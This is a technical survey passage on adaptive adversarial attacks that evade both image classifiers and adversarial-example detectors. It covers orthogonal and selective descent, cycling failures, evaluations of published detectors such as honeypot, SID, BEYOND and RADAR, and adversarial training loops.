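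Conflicts about as strong as the example's −0.8 occur in real networks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients on 1,000 images that PGD had already made a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel. One of its detector's two scores measures how poorly the features in the network's earlier layers can be rebuilt from its last layer. The direction that worsened the classifier's answer and the direction that lowered this score had a median cosine of −0.762, and the cosine was negative on 99.8% of the images. The cosine is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so −1 means they are exactly opposed.

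If the gradients stay fixed and all steps have the same length, a classifier step followed by a detector step makes 1 + c steps of progress against each stage, where c is the cosine between the two gradients. When c is −0.762, that is 0.24 of a step, because each step undoes 0.76 of the other's progress.

### The orthogonal step

The remedy is to remove from the classifier step the part that affects the detector:

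g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂)/‖g₂‖²)g₂,

where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂. The result is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. When the attack turns to the detector, it exchanges g₁ and g₂ in the formula so that the detector step leaves the classifier's answer alone.

In the example, the formula gives

(1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).

Scaled to length 0.5, the step is (0.3, 0.4). The first step takes the attack to (0.3, 0.4), where D is 0 but the classifier is still correct. The second takes it to (0.6, 0.8), where D is still 0 and the classifier is wrong, so the attack succeeds in two steps instead of seven.

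Each orthogonal step raises δ₁ by 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a plain classifier step, but the next step doesn't undo any of that gain. In general, an orthogonal step keeps √(1 − c²) of a full step's progress, which is 0.65 at Yun and colleagues' median cosine. At that cosine, one orthogonal step for each stage would gain about 2.7 times as much as one plain step for each.

The orthogonal step is also a weighted sum, g₁ + λg₂, in which the attack recalculates the weight λ = −(g₁ · g₂)/‖g₂‖² at each step. In the example λ is 0.8, which is one of the fixed weights that led the attack to (1, 1). The cycling attack does not end there because it switches to the detector once the classifier gives a wrong answer.

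The published formulas differ from this standard form. Carlini divides by ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ instead of ‖g₂‖², which makes the result orthogonal to the detector's gradient only if the two gradients have the same length. If the classifier's gradient is twice as long as the detector's, half of the conflict remains. Bryniarski and colleagues subtract the projection of the detector's gradient onto the classifier's gradient. Their formula, read literally, changes only the length of the classifier's gradient when the two conflict. In the example it would give (1.8, 0), which points the same way as the original step. They write that the result should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so they evidently mean the standard form.

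*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses Bryniarski and colleagues' notation but a different rule for switching. The attack targets the classifier while the label is correct and the detector while the detector flags the input. Both conditions can hold at once, so anyone who implements the attack has to decide which takes priority.

The step can also stop being orthogonal when PGD reduces it to its signs. The signs of (0.36, 0.48) are (1, 1), and a step in that direction raises D by 0.2 per unit of change in each value. To keep the step orthogonal, an attacker has to scale the whole vector instead of taking signs. Projecting back into the budget can also change the direction.

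The formula doesn't always help. If g₁ and g₂ agree, the orthogonal step removes movement that would have helped against both stages, so it makes sense to apply the correction only when their dot product is negative. If the two directions are exactly opposed, the subtraction leaves nothing. If the detector masks its gradient, g₂ may be zero or meaningless, and the attack needs a repair such as BPDA before it can cycle.

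With three stages, a step for one stage must not disturb either of the others. The attacker removes the part of g₁ that lies in the plane spanned by g₂ and g₃. Subtracting g₁'s projections onto g₂ and g₃ separately does this only if g₂ and g₃ are at right angles. An image has thousands of values, so there are usually many directions left, but progress along them will be slow if g₁ lies mostly in that plane.

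Experiments have not shown that any one update rule is best. Bryniarski and colleagues found that selective descent did better than orthogonal descent against one of the detectors they tested. They advise against using their attack blindly and say that another way of avoiding waste may suit a future defence better. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Yun and colleagues' detector kept 33.7% robust accuracy under an orthogonal attack but only 20.7% to 23.4% under a weighted sum. They took the protocol for the orthogonal attack from an earlier paper, so differences in settings may explain part of the gap. Accuracy under the weighted sum was lowest at λ = 1, the largest weight they tried, so a larger one might have lowered it further.

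### When cycling does not settle

A cycling attack can keep undoing its own progress because no permitted input beats both stages, even though each can be beaten separately. Suppose that the budget in the example falls to 0.5 and the detector now accepts only scores of 0 or less. To fool the classifier, δ₁ must be 0.5. Even with δ₂ at its limit of 0.5, D is then 0.1, so the detector rejects the input. Plain alternation with steps of length 0.5 ends up moving between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5) forever.

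Steps that are too large can produce the same behaviour even when a solution exists. With the original detector, which accepts scores up to 0.1, and a budget of 0.8, plain alternation gets stuck between (0.8, 0.8), which the detector rejects, and (0.4, 0.8), which the classifier labels correctly. The point halfway between them, (0.6, 0.8), evades both stages. At δ₂ = 0.8, every solution has δ₁ between 0.5 and 0.725, and the steps jump over this range in both directions.

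Carlini writes that plain and orthogonal steps are equivalent given enough iterations. That holds in the example with a budget of 1, but with a budget of 0.8 and steps of length 0.5, plain alternation never succeeds. With steps of length 0.2, it succeeds at step 14. An attack can start with large steps and then shorten them, as one of the attacks in *GraphRectify* does.

When an attack keeps jumping between two points that fail in opposite ways, a binary search along the line between them may find a solution. Tramèr and colleagues used a search of this kind against a detector with two opposed checks. One check rejected inputs whose predictions changed under random noise. The other rejected inputs that were too far from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example with high confidence, then searched the line between it and the original image:

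1. Test the midpoint of the current interval.
2. If it withstands noise but lies too far from the boundary, move closer to the boundary.
3. If it lies near the boundary but doesn't withstand noise, move away from the boundary.
4. If it fails both checks, make a new adversarial example and start again.

The first version of the attack tested 1,000 points along the line. It sometimes failed because the only suitable point lay less than a ten-thousandth of the way from the original image to the adversarial example. A binary search can reach that scale in fourteen halvings. It defeated the defence completely, but it relied on the two checks failing on opposite sides of the solution.

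Orthogonal steps can also drift across a curved boundary. The estimate η(g₁ · g₂) is exact only if the detector's score changes at a constant rate. An orthogonal step makes this estimate zero, but a curved score still changes by an amount that grows roughly with η². Suppose a detector accepts inputs within a distance of 1 from some point, and the attack is exactly on this boundary. An orthogonal step of length 0.5 runs along the tangent and ends 1.118 from the centre. Five steps of length 0.1, each with a newly computed direction, end at 1.025. The smaller steps cover the same distance but drift outwards only about a fifth as much. The attack still needs occasional detector steps to correct the drift, and if the curvature is strong, these can undo much of its progress.

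An orthogonal attack can also stall at the edge of the budget. With a budget of 0.6 in the example, its second step would lead to (0.6, 0.8), but projection leaves it at (0.6, 0.6), where D is 0.12, just above the detector's limit. The orthogonal detector step only raises δ₂, which is already at its maximum, so the attack stays where it is. A plain detector step of length 0.1 would also lower δ₁ and reach (0.52, 0.6), which beats both stages. When an orthogonal attack stalls, a tester can therefore try plain steps with little extra effort.

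### Keeping the best joint result

Cycling attacks often lose a successful input after finding it. Selective descent takes a step against the detector whenever the classifier gives the target label, even if the detector already accepts the input. In the seven-step example, with a budget of 1, an eighth step would move the attack from its solution at (0.8, 0.9) to (0.4, 1), where the classifier is correct again. A tester who ran eight steps and checked only the last input would record the attack as a failure.

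In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples returned the last input of a run, even if an earlier one had succeeded. Their "silent success" indicator flags such runs, and a wrapper that records the best input from the run fixes the problem. The fault matters more for cycling attacks than for ordinary PGD, because a cycling attack deliberately takes steps that can move it further from one of its two goals.

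An attack with a fixed weight can also step past a solution. With λ = 0.8 and steps of length 0.5, the weighted attack in the example reaches (0.6, 0.8) at step 2 and would succeed if it stopped there. Its third step ends at (0.9, 1), where D is 0.12 and the detector rejects the input. Some failures that testers blame on a poor weight may occur only because the attack didn't save a successful input from an earlier step.

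If no input has beaten both stages, the attacker needs a way to decide which input came closest. The loss from the latest step isn't comparable across inputs, since a cycling attack uses a different loss for each stage. The lowest classifier loss and the lowest detector score may also come from two different inputs. The shortfall in the table avoids this because it is the larger of the two amounts by which an input misses the conditions. For a real classifier and detector, the attacker should first put the two shortfalls on comparable scales. If a stage is random, the tester should also rerun the saved input with fresh random numbers.

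The record of shortfalls also shows whether a run ended too soon. In the plain attack, the shortfalls after the three classifier steps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At that rate the next classifier step would succeed, even though the shortfall rises to 0.2 at step 6.

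## What have cycling attacks revealed about published detectors?

By 2021, cycling attacks had defeated four detectors whose developers had reported attack success rates of 13% or less. Attacks that handled the conflict between stages differently defeated other detectors. A few detectors kept most of their accuracy when testers attacked the classifier and detector together.

### The honeypot detector

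The honeypot detector, which Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2020, sets a trap for the attacker. During training, the developers teach the classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain small pattern, called a trapdoor. An attack that follows the gradient tends to find this easy route to a wrong answer, and the network's internal activations then resemble those that the trapdoor produces. Let h(x) be the activations of a hidden layer and φ their average over images that contain the trapdoor. The detector rejects x if the cosine similarity

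h(x) · φ / (‖h(x)‖‖φ‖)

exceeds a threshold.

The detector's developers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks at a budget of 8/255. They reported 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which had a budget 6.3 times as large. Carlini attacked a baseline version of the detector within the original budget. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two losses, with λ hand-tuned to 8, lowered the AUC to 0.46. Switching between the stages, with classifier steps orthogonal to the detector's gradient, lowered it to 0.02, and the detector caught none of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%.

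A detector with an AUC of 0.46 can still be useful, even though that is slightly worse than guessing. If it scored 30% of attacked images above every clean image and most of the rest below, it could catch 30% of attacks with no false alarms. An AUC of 0.02 rules this out, because at most 2% of attacked images can then score above every clean one. The second attack changed both the switching and the orthogonal correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

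Such a low AUC could also help a defender. It means the attacked images resemble the trapdoor less than clean images do, so the defender could start rejecting images with unusually low scores too. An attacker who expected this would stop lowering the score once it reached the normal range.

The developers had also claimed security against an attacker who doesn't know the signature φ. Carlini estimated φ by generating ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their activations. This worked because the detector relies on such examples resembling φ. The attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

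In response, the developers added randomness and further layers to the defence, and Carlini did not test the new version. Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked a version of the honeypot detector that uses neuron randomisation, which randomly leaves some neurons out of the comparison. Their orthogonal attack succeeded every time at a false-positive rate of 5%, even with a perturbation budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255.

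### Four detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested three other detectors in the same way:

- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise attacked images from the activations of the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform. Its developers expected attacked images to lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, where the two classifiers would disagree.
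- The steganalysis detector borrows a method for finding messages hidden in pictures. It measures how differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, a pattern that an adversarial change tends to disturb.

The table gives attack success rates at a budget of 0.01, with each detector set to a false-positive rate of 5%. The new attacks were targeted, with the wrong label chosen at random.

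| Detector | Images | Developers' figure | Selective descent | Orthogonal descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

With a budget of 8/255, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

These results show that the detectors were weak, but not how much of the improvement came from cycling. Bryniarski and colleagues compared their attacks with the developers' figures, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum given the same number of steps. The honeypot detector is the only one with a result of that kind, from Carlini, whose weighted sum had already brought the AUC below 0.5.

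The results for dense-layer analysis show most clearly why a detector should be tested with more than one attack. At a false-positive rate of 50%, selective descent, the simpler method, succeeded 44.1% of the time against this detector, compared with 16.3% for orthogonal descent. Both always succeeded at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Orthogonal descent did better than selective descent against the honeypot detector (93% to 50.5%) and SID (76.6% to 49.1%), also at a false-positive rate of 50%. It may have done worse against dense-layer analysis because the gradients of the classifier and the detector often agree, which would make the orthogonal correction counterproductive. Measuring the angle between the gradients would test this.

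Dense-layer analysis keeps 62.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 under the orthogonal attack but only 17% under selective descent, so a tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would overstate its robustness. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* and Yun and colleagues both repeat the higher figure. Their other orthogonal-attack results for the 2021 detectors also equal 100% minus Bryniarski and colleagues' success rates, to the last decimal place, so they don't appear to come from new tests. Yun and colleagues present the whole table as results for one CIFAR-10 network, although the steganalysis figures match those from ImageNet.

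Bryniarski and colleagues obtained the steganalysis result on their own version of the detector. The original code was in MATLAB, so they rewrote it in another framework. They replaced its final stage, an ensemble of linear classifiers, with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics, and built a differentiable approximation of the step that sorts pixel differences into whole numbers. Their 98.8% is good evidence that these statistics don't reliably reveal an attack, but the original ensemble might have failed at a different rate. They left out a second, richer set of statistics that the developers had proposed, because they expected it to help only marginally. For the other three detectors, they used the developers' own code and trained models. The developers of the honeypot detector and of dense-layer analysis confirmed that the adversarial examples worked.

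### A switching attack with the wrong objective

Switching between stages doesn't help much if the attack pursues the wrong goal at one of them. Asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence from 2020, trains a separate detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to give high scores to cats and low scores to everything else, even when PGD has altered the other images to raise its score. The defence has two versions:

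- The integrated version runs an ordinary classifier and then asks the predicted class's detector for a score. It rejects the image if the score is too low.
- The generative version has no separate classifier. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if even that score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks. It was simple, it showed no sign of hiding its gradients, and its developers had designed an adaptive attack for it.

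The developers' attack on the integrated version switched between stages, but it also optimised against detectors that didn't affect the outcome. Suppose the classifier now labels an image "dog" and the dog detector still rejects it. Raising the truck detector's score from 1 to 4 would improve the attack's loss, but the defence would still reject the image.

The attack on the generative version had a similar fault. It raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors without taking the correct class's score into account. Suppose the cat detector gives a picture of a cat a score of 5 and the dog detector gives it 3. Raising both scores by 4 improves the attack's loss from 3 to 7, but the answer is still "cat".

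Tramèr and colleagues avoided both faults by fixing a target class in advance. Against the generative version, they raised the target's score relative to the highest other score until the target was ahead, then raised the target's score alone. At a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the robust accuracy of the integrated version fell from 30% to 11%, and that of the generative version fell from 55% to 37%. Ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 37% without any detector.

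The new attack tried every wrong class in turn, so part of the drop may come from a longer search. But doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues therefore thought a better attack was unlikely to reduce the remaining accuracy by much, though they had no proof.

They also found a likely flaw in the training. Each detector learned to keep its score low on altered images of other classes, but not to keep it high on altered images of its own class. An attacker could therefore succeed partly by lowering the correct detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on altered versions of every image.

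### Tests that pull in opposite directions

Some detectors combine two tests designed to be hard to pass together. They reject an image if slight noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if the classifier is unusually confident. A standard attack usually fails one of these tests. Attacks that minimize the change needed to cause an error stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the answer. Attacks that keep raising the loss, such as PGD, produce extreme confidence.

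"The Odds are Odd", a detector from 2019, combines both requirements in one statistic. Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class's score and the score of some other class. The detector adds random noise δ to the image and computes the average drop in the margin:

m(x) − E[m(x + δ)].

It rejects the image if the drop is too large for any other class. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 3.

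| Image | Margin | Average margin under noise | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 | reject |
| Attacked, very high confidence | 30 | 18 | 12 | reject |
| Attacked, with ordinary scores | 8 | 6 | 2 | accept |

The developers had tested their detector with PGD averaged over the noise. Averaging made the adversarial examples less sensitive to noise, but PGD's usual loss still drove the margin far above normal, and most attacks failed. The developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

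Tramèr and colleagues aimed for the last row of the table. They took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z is the full list of class scores. A perfect match gives the wrong label with an ordinary margin, so one loss serves both goals and needs no weight. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A stronger version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise instead of one, caught only 10%, because it had to make each test more lenient to keep the same false-positive rate.

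The detector still caught some images because matching the scores on x′ alone doesn't control the scores after the detector adds noise. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the same matching loss over noisy copies. The detector caught none of the resulting images, and all of them fooled the classifier. The developers' attack had also averaged over noisy copies, so the decisive change was the loss.

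This attack avoids the conflict between stages without cycling, because it copies an input that already satisfies both requirements. It may work less well if the classifier was adversarially trained, since earlier research found such classifiers' scores hard to match. Tramèr and colleagues left that combination as an open question.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength", also from 2019, proposed the detector with two opposed checks that Tramèr and colleagues defeated by binary search. The detector rejects images that are too sensitive to noise or too far from the decision boundary. It estimates that distance by counting the steps a gradient attack needs to change the label.

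A strange result in the original tests led Tramèr and colleagues to a flaw in this count. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss but 32% of the time with a loss based on the margin. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most. The developers' version of PGD didn't take the sign of the gradient or otherwise scale it. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the classifier is confident, so the attack hardly changed the input.

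The detector's distance check used the same unscaled steps, so its step count depended on the gradient's length as well as the distance to the boundary, which made it a poor measure of that distance. Tramèr and colleagues' binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples. That result applies to the detector as built, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it would probably have done better with standard PGD steps.

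In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue explicitly that conflict between tests makes their detector, BEYOND, more secure. BEYOND creates 50 altered copies of an image, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours, and passes the image and its copies to a second network trained without labels. One test checks whether the second network gives the copies the same label that the classifier gave the image. The other checks whether the second network's internal representations of the image and its copies are similar. They argue that an attacker needs a large change to pass the first test and a small one to pass the second, so the gradients of the two tests cancel.

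Gradients cancel only if the attacker adds them together, and orthogonal descent is designed to avoid this. It worked much better against BEYOND at a larger budget. Yun and colleagues report that, at a 5% false-positive rate, BEYOND's robust accuracy under the orthogonal attack was 88.4% at a budget of 0.01 but only 13.8% at 8/255. At the smaller budget, few images may pass both tests, or the attack may have missed them. At 8/255, such images clearly exist for most inputs. The conflict between the tests seems to have increased the change an attacker needs without making the attack impossible.

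### Detectors that held up

Not every joint attack has succeeded. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, designed a detector for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the current representation:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ).

Karkar and colleagues treat the corrections as steps along a path through the network. An attacked image starts close to images of one class and ends among those of another, so it should take an unusual step somewhere. For each block, the detector records the step's average squared length and its cosine with a fixed vector. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image as clean or attacked. They also trained some classifiers to move clean images as little as possible, so that attacked images would stand out more.

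They tested the detector, which they call the transport detector, with two joint attacks on CIFAR-10. Both attacks started from images that already fooled the classifier but not the detector.

- The first attack treated the classifier and detector as one system that outputs either a label or "detected". It used only these outputs, with a limit of 50 rounds and 10,000 evaluations. On an ordinary network, 16.5% of 1,700 detected images became undetected while still fooling the classifier. On a network with the special training, the figure was 6.8%.
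- The second attack first looked for a set of step lengths and cosines that the forest would accept. It then searched for an image that produced roughly those values, fooled the classifier and stayed close to the original. This succeeded for 14% of detected images on the specially trained network.

Karkar and colleagues conclude that the detection rate drops to 85% at worst. That is true of the specially trained network, but on the ordinary network the rate would drop to about 82%. The detector there initially caught 98.6% of the successful adversarial examples from the same starting attack, and it would lose 16.5% of those.

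Neither attack was as strong as it could have been. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the first attack could use only the final decisions. The second attack set its target values without checking whether any image could produce them, then tried to reach them using a sum of three terms with fixed weights.

A cycling attack could train a smooth network to approximate the forest, use that network's gradients for the detector steps, and test every image against the real forest. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for random forests, or a different classifier loss, would probably do better. They also expect their best version of the detector to be harder to beat, because it adds a second forest specific to the predicted class. The 85% detection rate on the specially trained network is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack may well lower.

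ContraNet, a detector from 2022, did much better against cycling attacks than the four detectors from 2021. According to *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, it kept 89.8% robust accuracy under orthogonal descent and 89.7% under selective descent, at a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. The same table gives even higher figures for RADAR, a detector trained against such attacks. But orthogonal and selective descent are general methods, and a test of ContraNet would be more convincing if it also included an attack designed around how ContraNet works.

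### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Developers now usually attack the classifier and detector together, and their detectors often do far worse than against static attacks. Yun and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.9999 on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, which targets only the classifier. Under joint attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was at most 33.7%. The lowest figure, 20.7% under a weighted-sum attack, is also the least certain, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points over five runs.

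Yun and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients, to check whether their detector was hiding them. With 1,000 queries per image, the attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but accuracy was 97.6% with the full defence. This is only weak evidence of the detector's strength, because the attack used only the classifier's output and wasn't designed to lower the detector's score.

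Yun and colleagues got a much better result by pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier. Under the weighted attack, the combination kept at least 93.3% robust accuracy. The best single classifier on RobustBench keeps about 75%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Yun and colleagues counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and they counted a rejected image as a success for the defence. The combination may be strong, since an adversarially trained classifier could force the attacker to make changes that are easier to detect, or the weighted attack may have been a poor one for this pair. Testing the pair with orthogonal and selective descent would help distinguish these explanations.

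*GraphRectify* reports an average AUC of 0.877 under four joint attacks. Each gave the classifier and detector terms the same fixed weight of 1, and none switched between stages. The results differ between attacks in a surprising way:

| Attack | Steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Attack on the score margin | 40 | 0.885 |
| PGD with momentum and shrinking steps | 100 | 0.912 |

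The detector did best against the longest attack and worst against a single-step attack. More steps should help an attacker, so this may be perturbation waste, where the extra steps fool the classifier by a wider margin but make the image easier to detect. The pattern could also arise because the developers trained the detector on PGD images, which the longer attacks resemble more closely, or because the single-step attack fooled the classifier less often, which AUC doesn't measure. A selective attack would be a simple way to test these explanations. The developers list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

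*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), from the same researchers as GraphRectify, instead leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier's probability for the classifier's chosen label falls below a threshold. The table shows how often images that had already fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of about 5%.

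| Images | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Two other attacks with the ℓ∞ budget gave results within about one percentage point of PGD's. Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used either in training, so the verifier had not simply learned to recognise one form of PGD. But all three attacks rely on similar gradient steps and would probably fail on many of the same images, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the verifier would withstand an attack that searches differently.

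The failures in the last column come partly from the size of the budget. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 therefore allows changes much larger than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size the same calculation gives 5.2, so 3.0 would be the tighter limit. This could explain why the ℓ2 attack did worse than PGD on STL-10 but far better on the other two datasets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the STL-10 images were larger.

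The ℓ2 results also show that AUC can be misleading. On SVHN, the verifier's AUC under this attack was 0.715, which suggests a moderately useful detector. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged only 2.4% of the attacked images, a lower rate than for clean ones. Most attacked images apparently scored higher than a typical clean image but stayed below the threshold. An attack that optimises against the detector only until the image passes would produce this pattern.

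## Can repeated attack and repair make every stage stronger?

When an adaptive attack beats a defence, the developer can retrain one stage on the inputs that got through, then attack again. Adversarial training is this kind of loop. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from 2018, and the only two whose claimed robustness they couldn't reduce used adversarial training. But both were single classifiers. In a multi-stage defence, retraining one stage may not strengthen the whole defence, and using a poor attack in the loop can weaken it.

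### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Write θ for the classifier's weights and δ for the change to the image. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the repair. For each batch of images, the developer does the following:

1. Run PGD against the current classifier.
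2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
3. Discard those images and make new ones next time, because the classifier has changed.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If the worst permitted change to an image gives a loss of 3 and PGD finds one that gives 1, training tries to reduce the loss of 1. It can lower that loss by making the classifier more robust or by making PGD worse at finding harmful changes.

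*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* extends the problem to a detector g with weights φ, while the classifier stays fixed:

min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( L(f(x + δ), y) + B(g(x + δ; φ)) ) ].

B is large when the detector accepts an altered image. A detector that flags every image would solve this problem as written, because the formula does not reward accepting clean images. The training procedure therefore fills half of each batch with clean images. Maximising the sum can also cause perturbation waste, so the developers replace the inner maximum with a selective or orthogonal attack.

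### Training detectors against attackers who know them

Metzen and colleagues ran a loop like this on CIFAR-10 in 2017. At each step, their attack moved the image by

α[(1 − σ) sign(∇L) + σ sign(∇B)],

with α set to a quarter of a colour level and a budget of one level, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Where the signs disagree, the step shrinks to α(1 − 2σ) in the classifier's direction, so the classifier wins every disagreement when σ is below 0.5 and the detector wins when it is above. During training they drew σ at random and attacked each image with a probability of one half.

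A detector trained only on attacks against the classifier did little better than guessing when σ was 0.3 or 0.4, and those attacks also cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every σ, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the false-positive rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy could mean that the detector catches 70% of attacked images and wrongly flags 30% of clean ones, or that it catches 45% and wrongly flags 5%.

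Metzen and colleagues saw a risk that the attacker and detector would keep adapting to each other and that the detector would forget what it had learned earlier, but training settled without careful tuning. They suggest that the gain may have come from there being fewer images that could fool both networks, or from those images becoming so irregularly scattered that gradient attacks rarely found them, which would be gradient masking. Their test can't show which explanation is right, because the retrained detector faced only the kind of attack it had trained on.

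The 2024 detector, RADAR, trained with a much larger budget of 16/255 and 100 attack steps. The experiments covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. Each detector first trained for 20 rounds on PGD images aimed at the classifier, then for 20 more on orthogonal attacks aimed at both networks. The table gives average attack success rates at a false-positive rate of 5%.

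| Images | Orthogonal attack, before and after retraining | Selective attack, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% → 1% | 85% → 2% |
| SVHN | 98% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 98% → 0% | 99% → 0% |

The developers ran the attacks anew against the retrained detectors, but they used only the training attack and a close relative of it. The orthogonal attack also succeeded up to 17% of the time at smaller budgets, but no more than 5% of the time against any detector at 16/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true rate at 16/255 must be at least 17% for at least one detector, and the attack missed most of the inputs that would have succeeded.

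The step size may partly explain this. Each step of 0.03 covers nearly half the budget, so a cycling attack can jump over solutions. After retraining, the attack's loss stalled at a high level, where it had previously dropped to zero. The developers took this as evidence of robustness, but oversized steps or a masked gradient would produce the same stall.

### A weak attack inside the loop

k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose layers keep only their largest values, is the clearest case of adversarial training gone wrong. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each layer kept the largest 10%. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss has small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau.

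The developers reported 13.1% robust accuracy for the defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 or fewer and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack apparently succeeded only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% for the adversarially trained version.

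The same network design, ResNet-18, keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack after ordinary adversarial training, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the protection that training would have given. PGD got stuck on the same plateaus in training as in testing, so the network learned to resist only the weak adversarial examples that PGD could find. ME-Net's adversarially trained variant lost robustness in a similar way. Training against the stronger attack would be the natural repair, but computing 20,000 gradients per step would make training thousands of times slower.

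The developers had also tested the defence with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less under attack.

Training against a one-step attack can fail even when the network has no special defence. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the one-step fast gradient sign method with seven steps of PGD for fine-tuning a whole pretrained network. At perturbation budgets of up to 8/255, robustness differed by less than one percentage point. At 16/255, the network trained with the one-step method was 10 points less robust because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

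### Repairs that leave the chain no stronger

In the earlier two-value example, the classifier fails when δ₁ is at least 0.5, and the detector accepts an input when D = 0.8δ₁ − 0.6δ₂ is at most 0.1. Suppose the developer hardens both stages, so the classifier fails only when δ₁ is at least 0.6 and the detector accepts an input only when D is at most 0. Each stage is now harder to beat individually, but the input (0.6, 0.8) still beats both.

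Suppose instead that the developer retrains the original detector on that input alone, and it learns to penalise high values of δ₂:

| Detector's score | Input (0.6, 0.8) | Input (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.8δ₁ − 0.6δ₂ | accepts (0) | rejects (0.96) |
| Retrained on the first input: 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ | rejects (0.96) | accepts (0) |
| Trained on both inputs: 0.8δ₁ | rejects (0.48) | rejects (0.48) |

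The repair closes one gap but opens the opposite one. Retraining on the second input alone could bring back the original detector and make the loop endless. With the same limit of 0.1, the detector trained on both inputs stops every attack that fools the classifier. But it also rejects any clean image whose δ₁ exceeds 0.125, so it may raise more false alarms.

An attack can also move to something the training left out, such as the correct class's detector in asymmetrical adversarial training.

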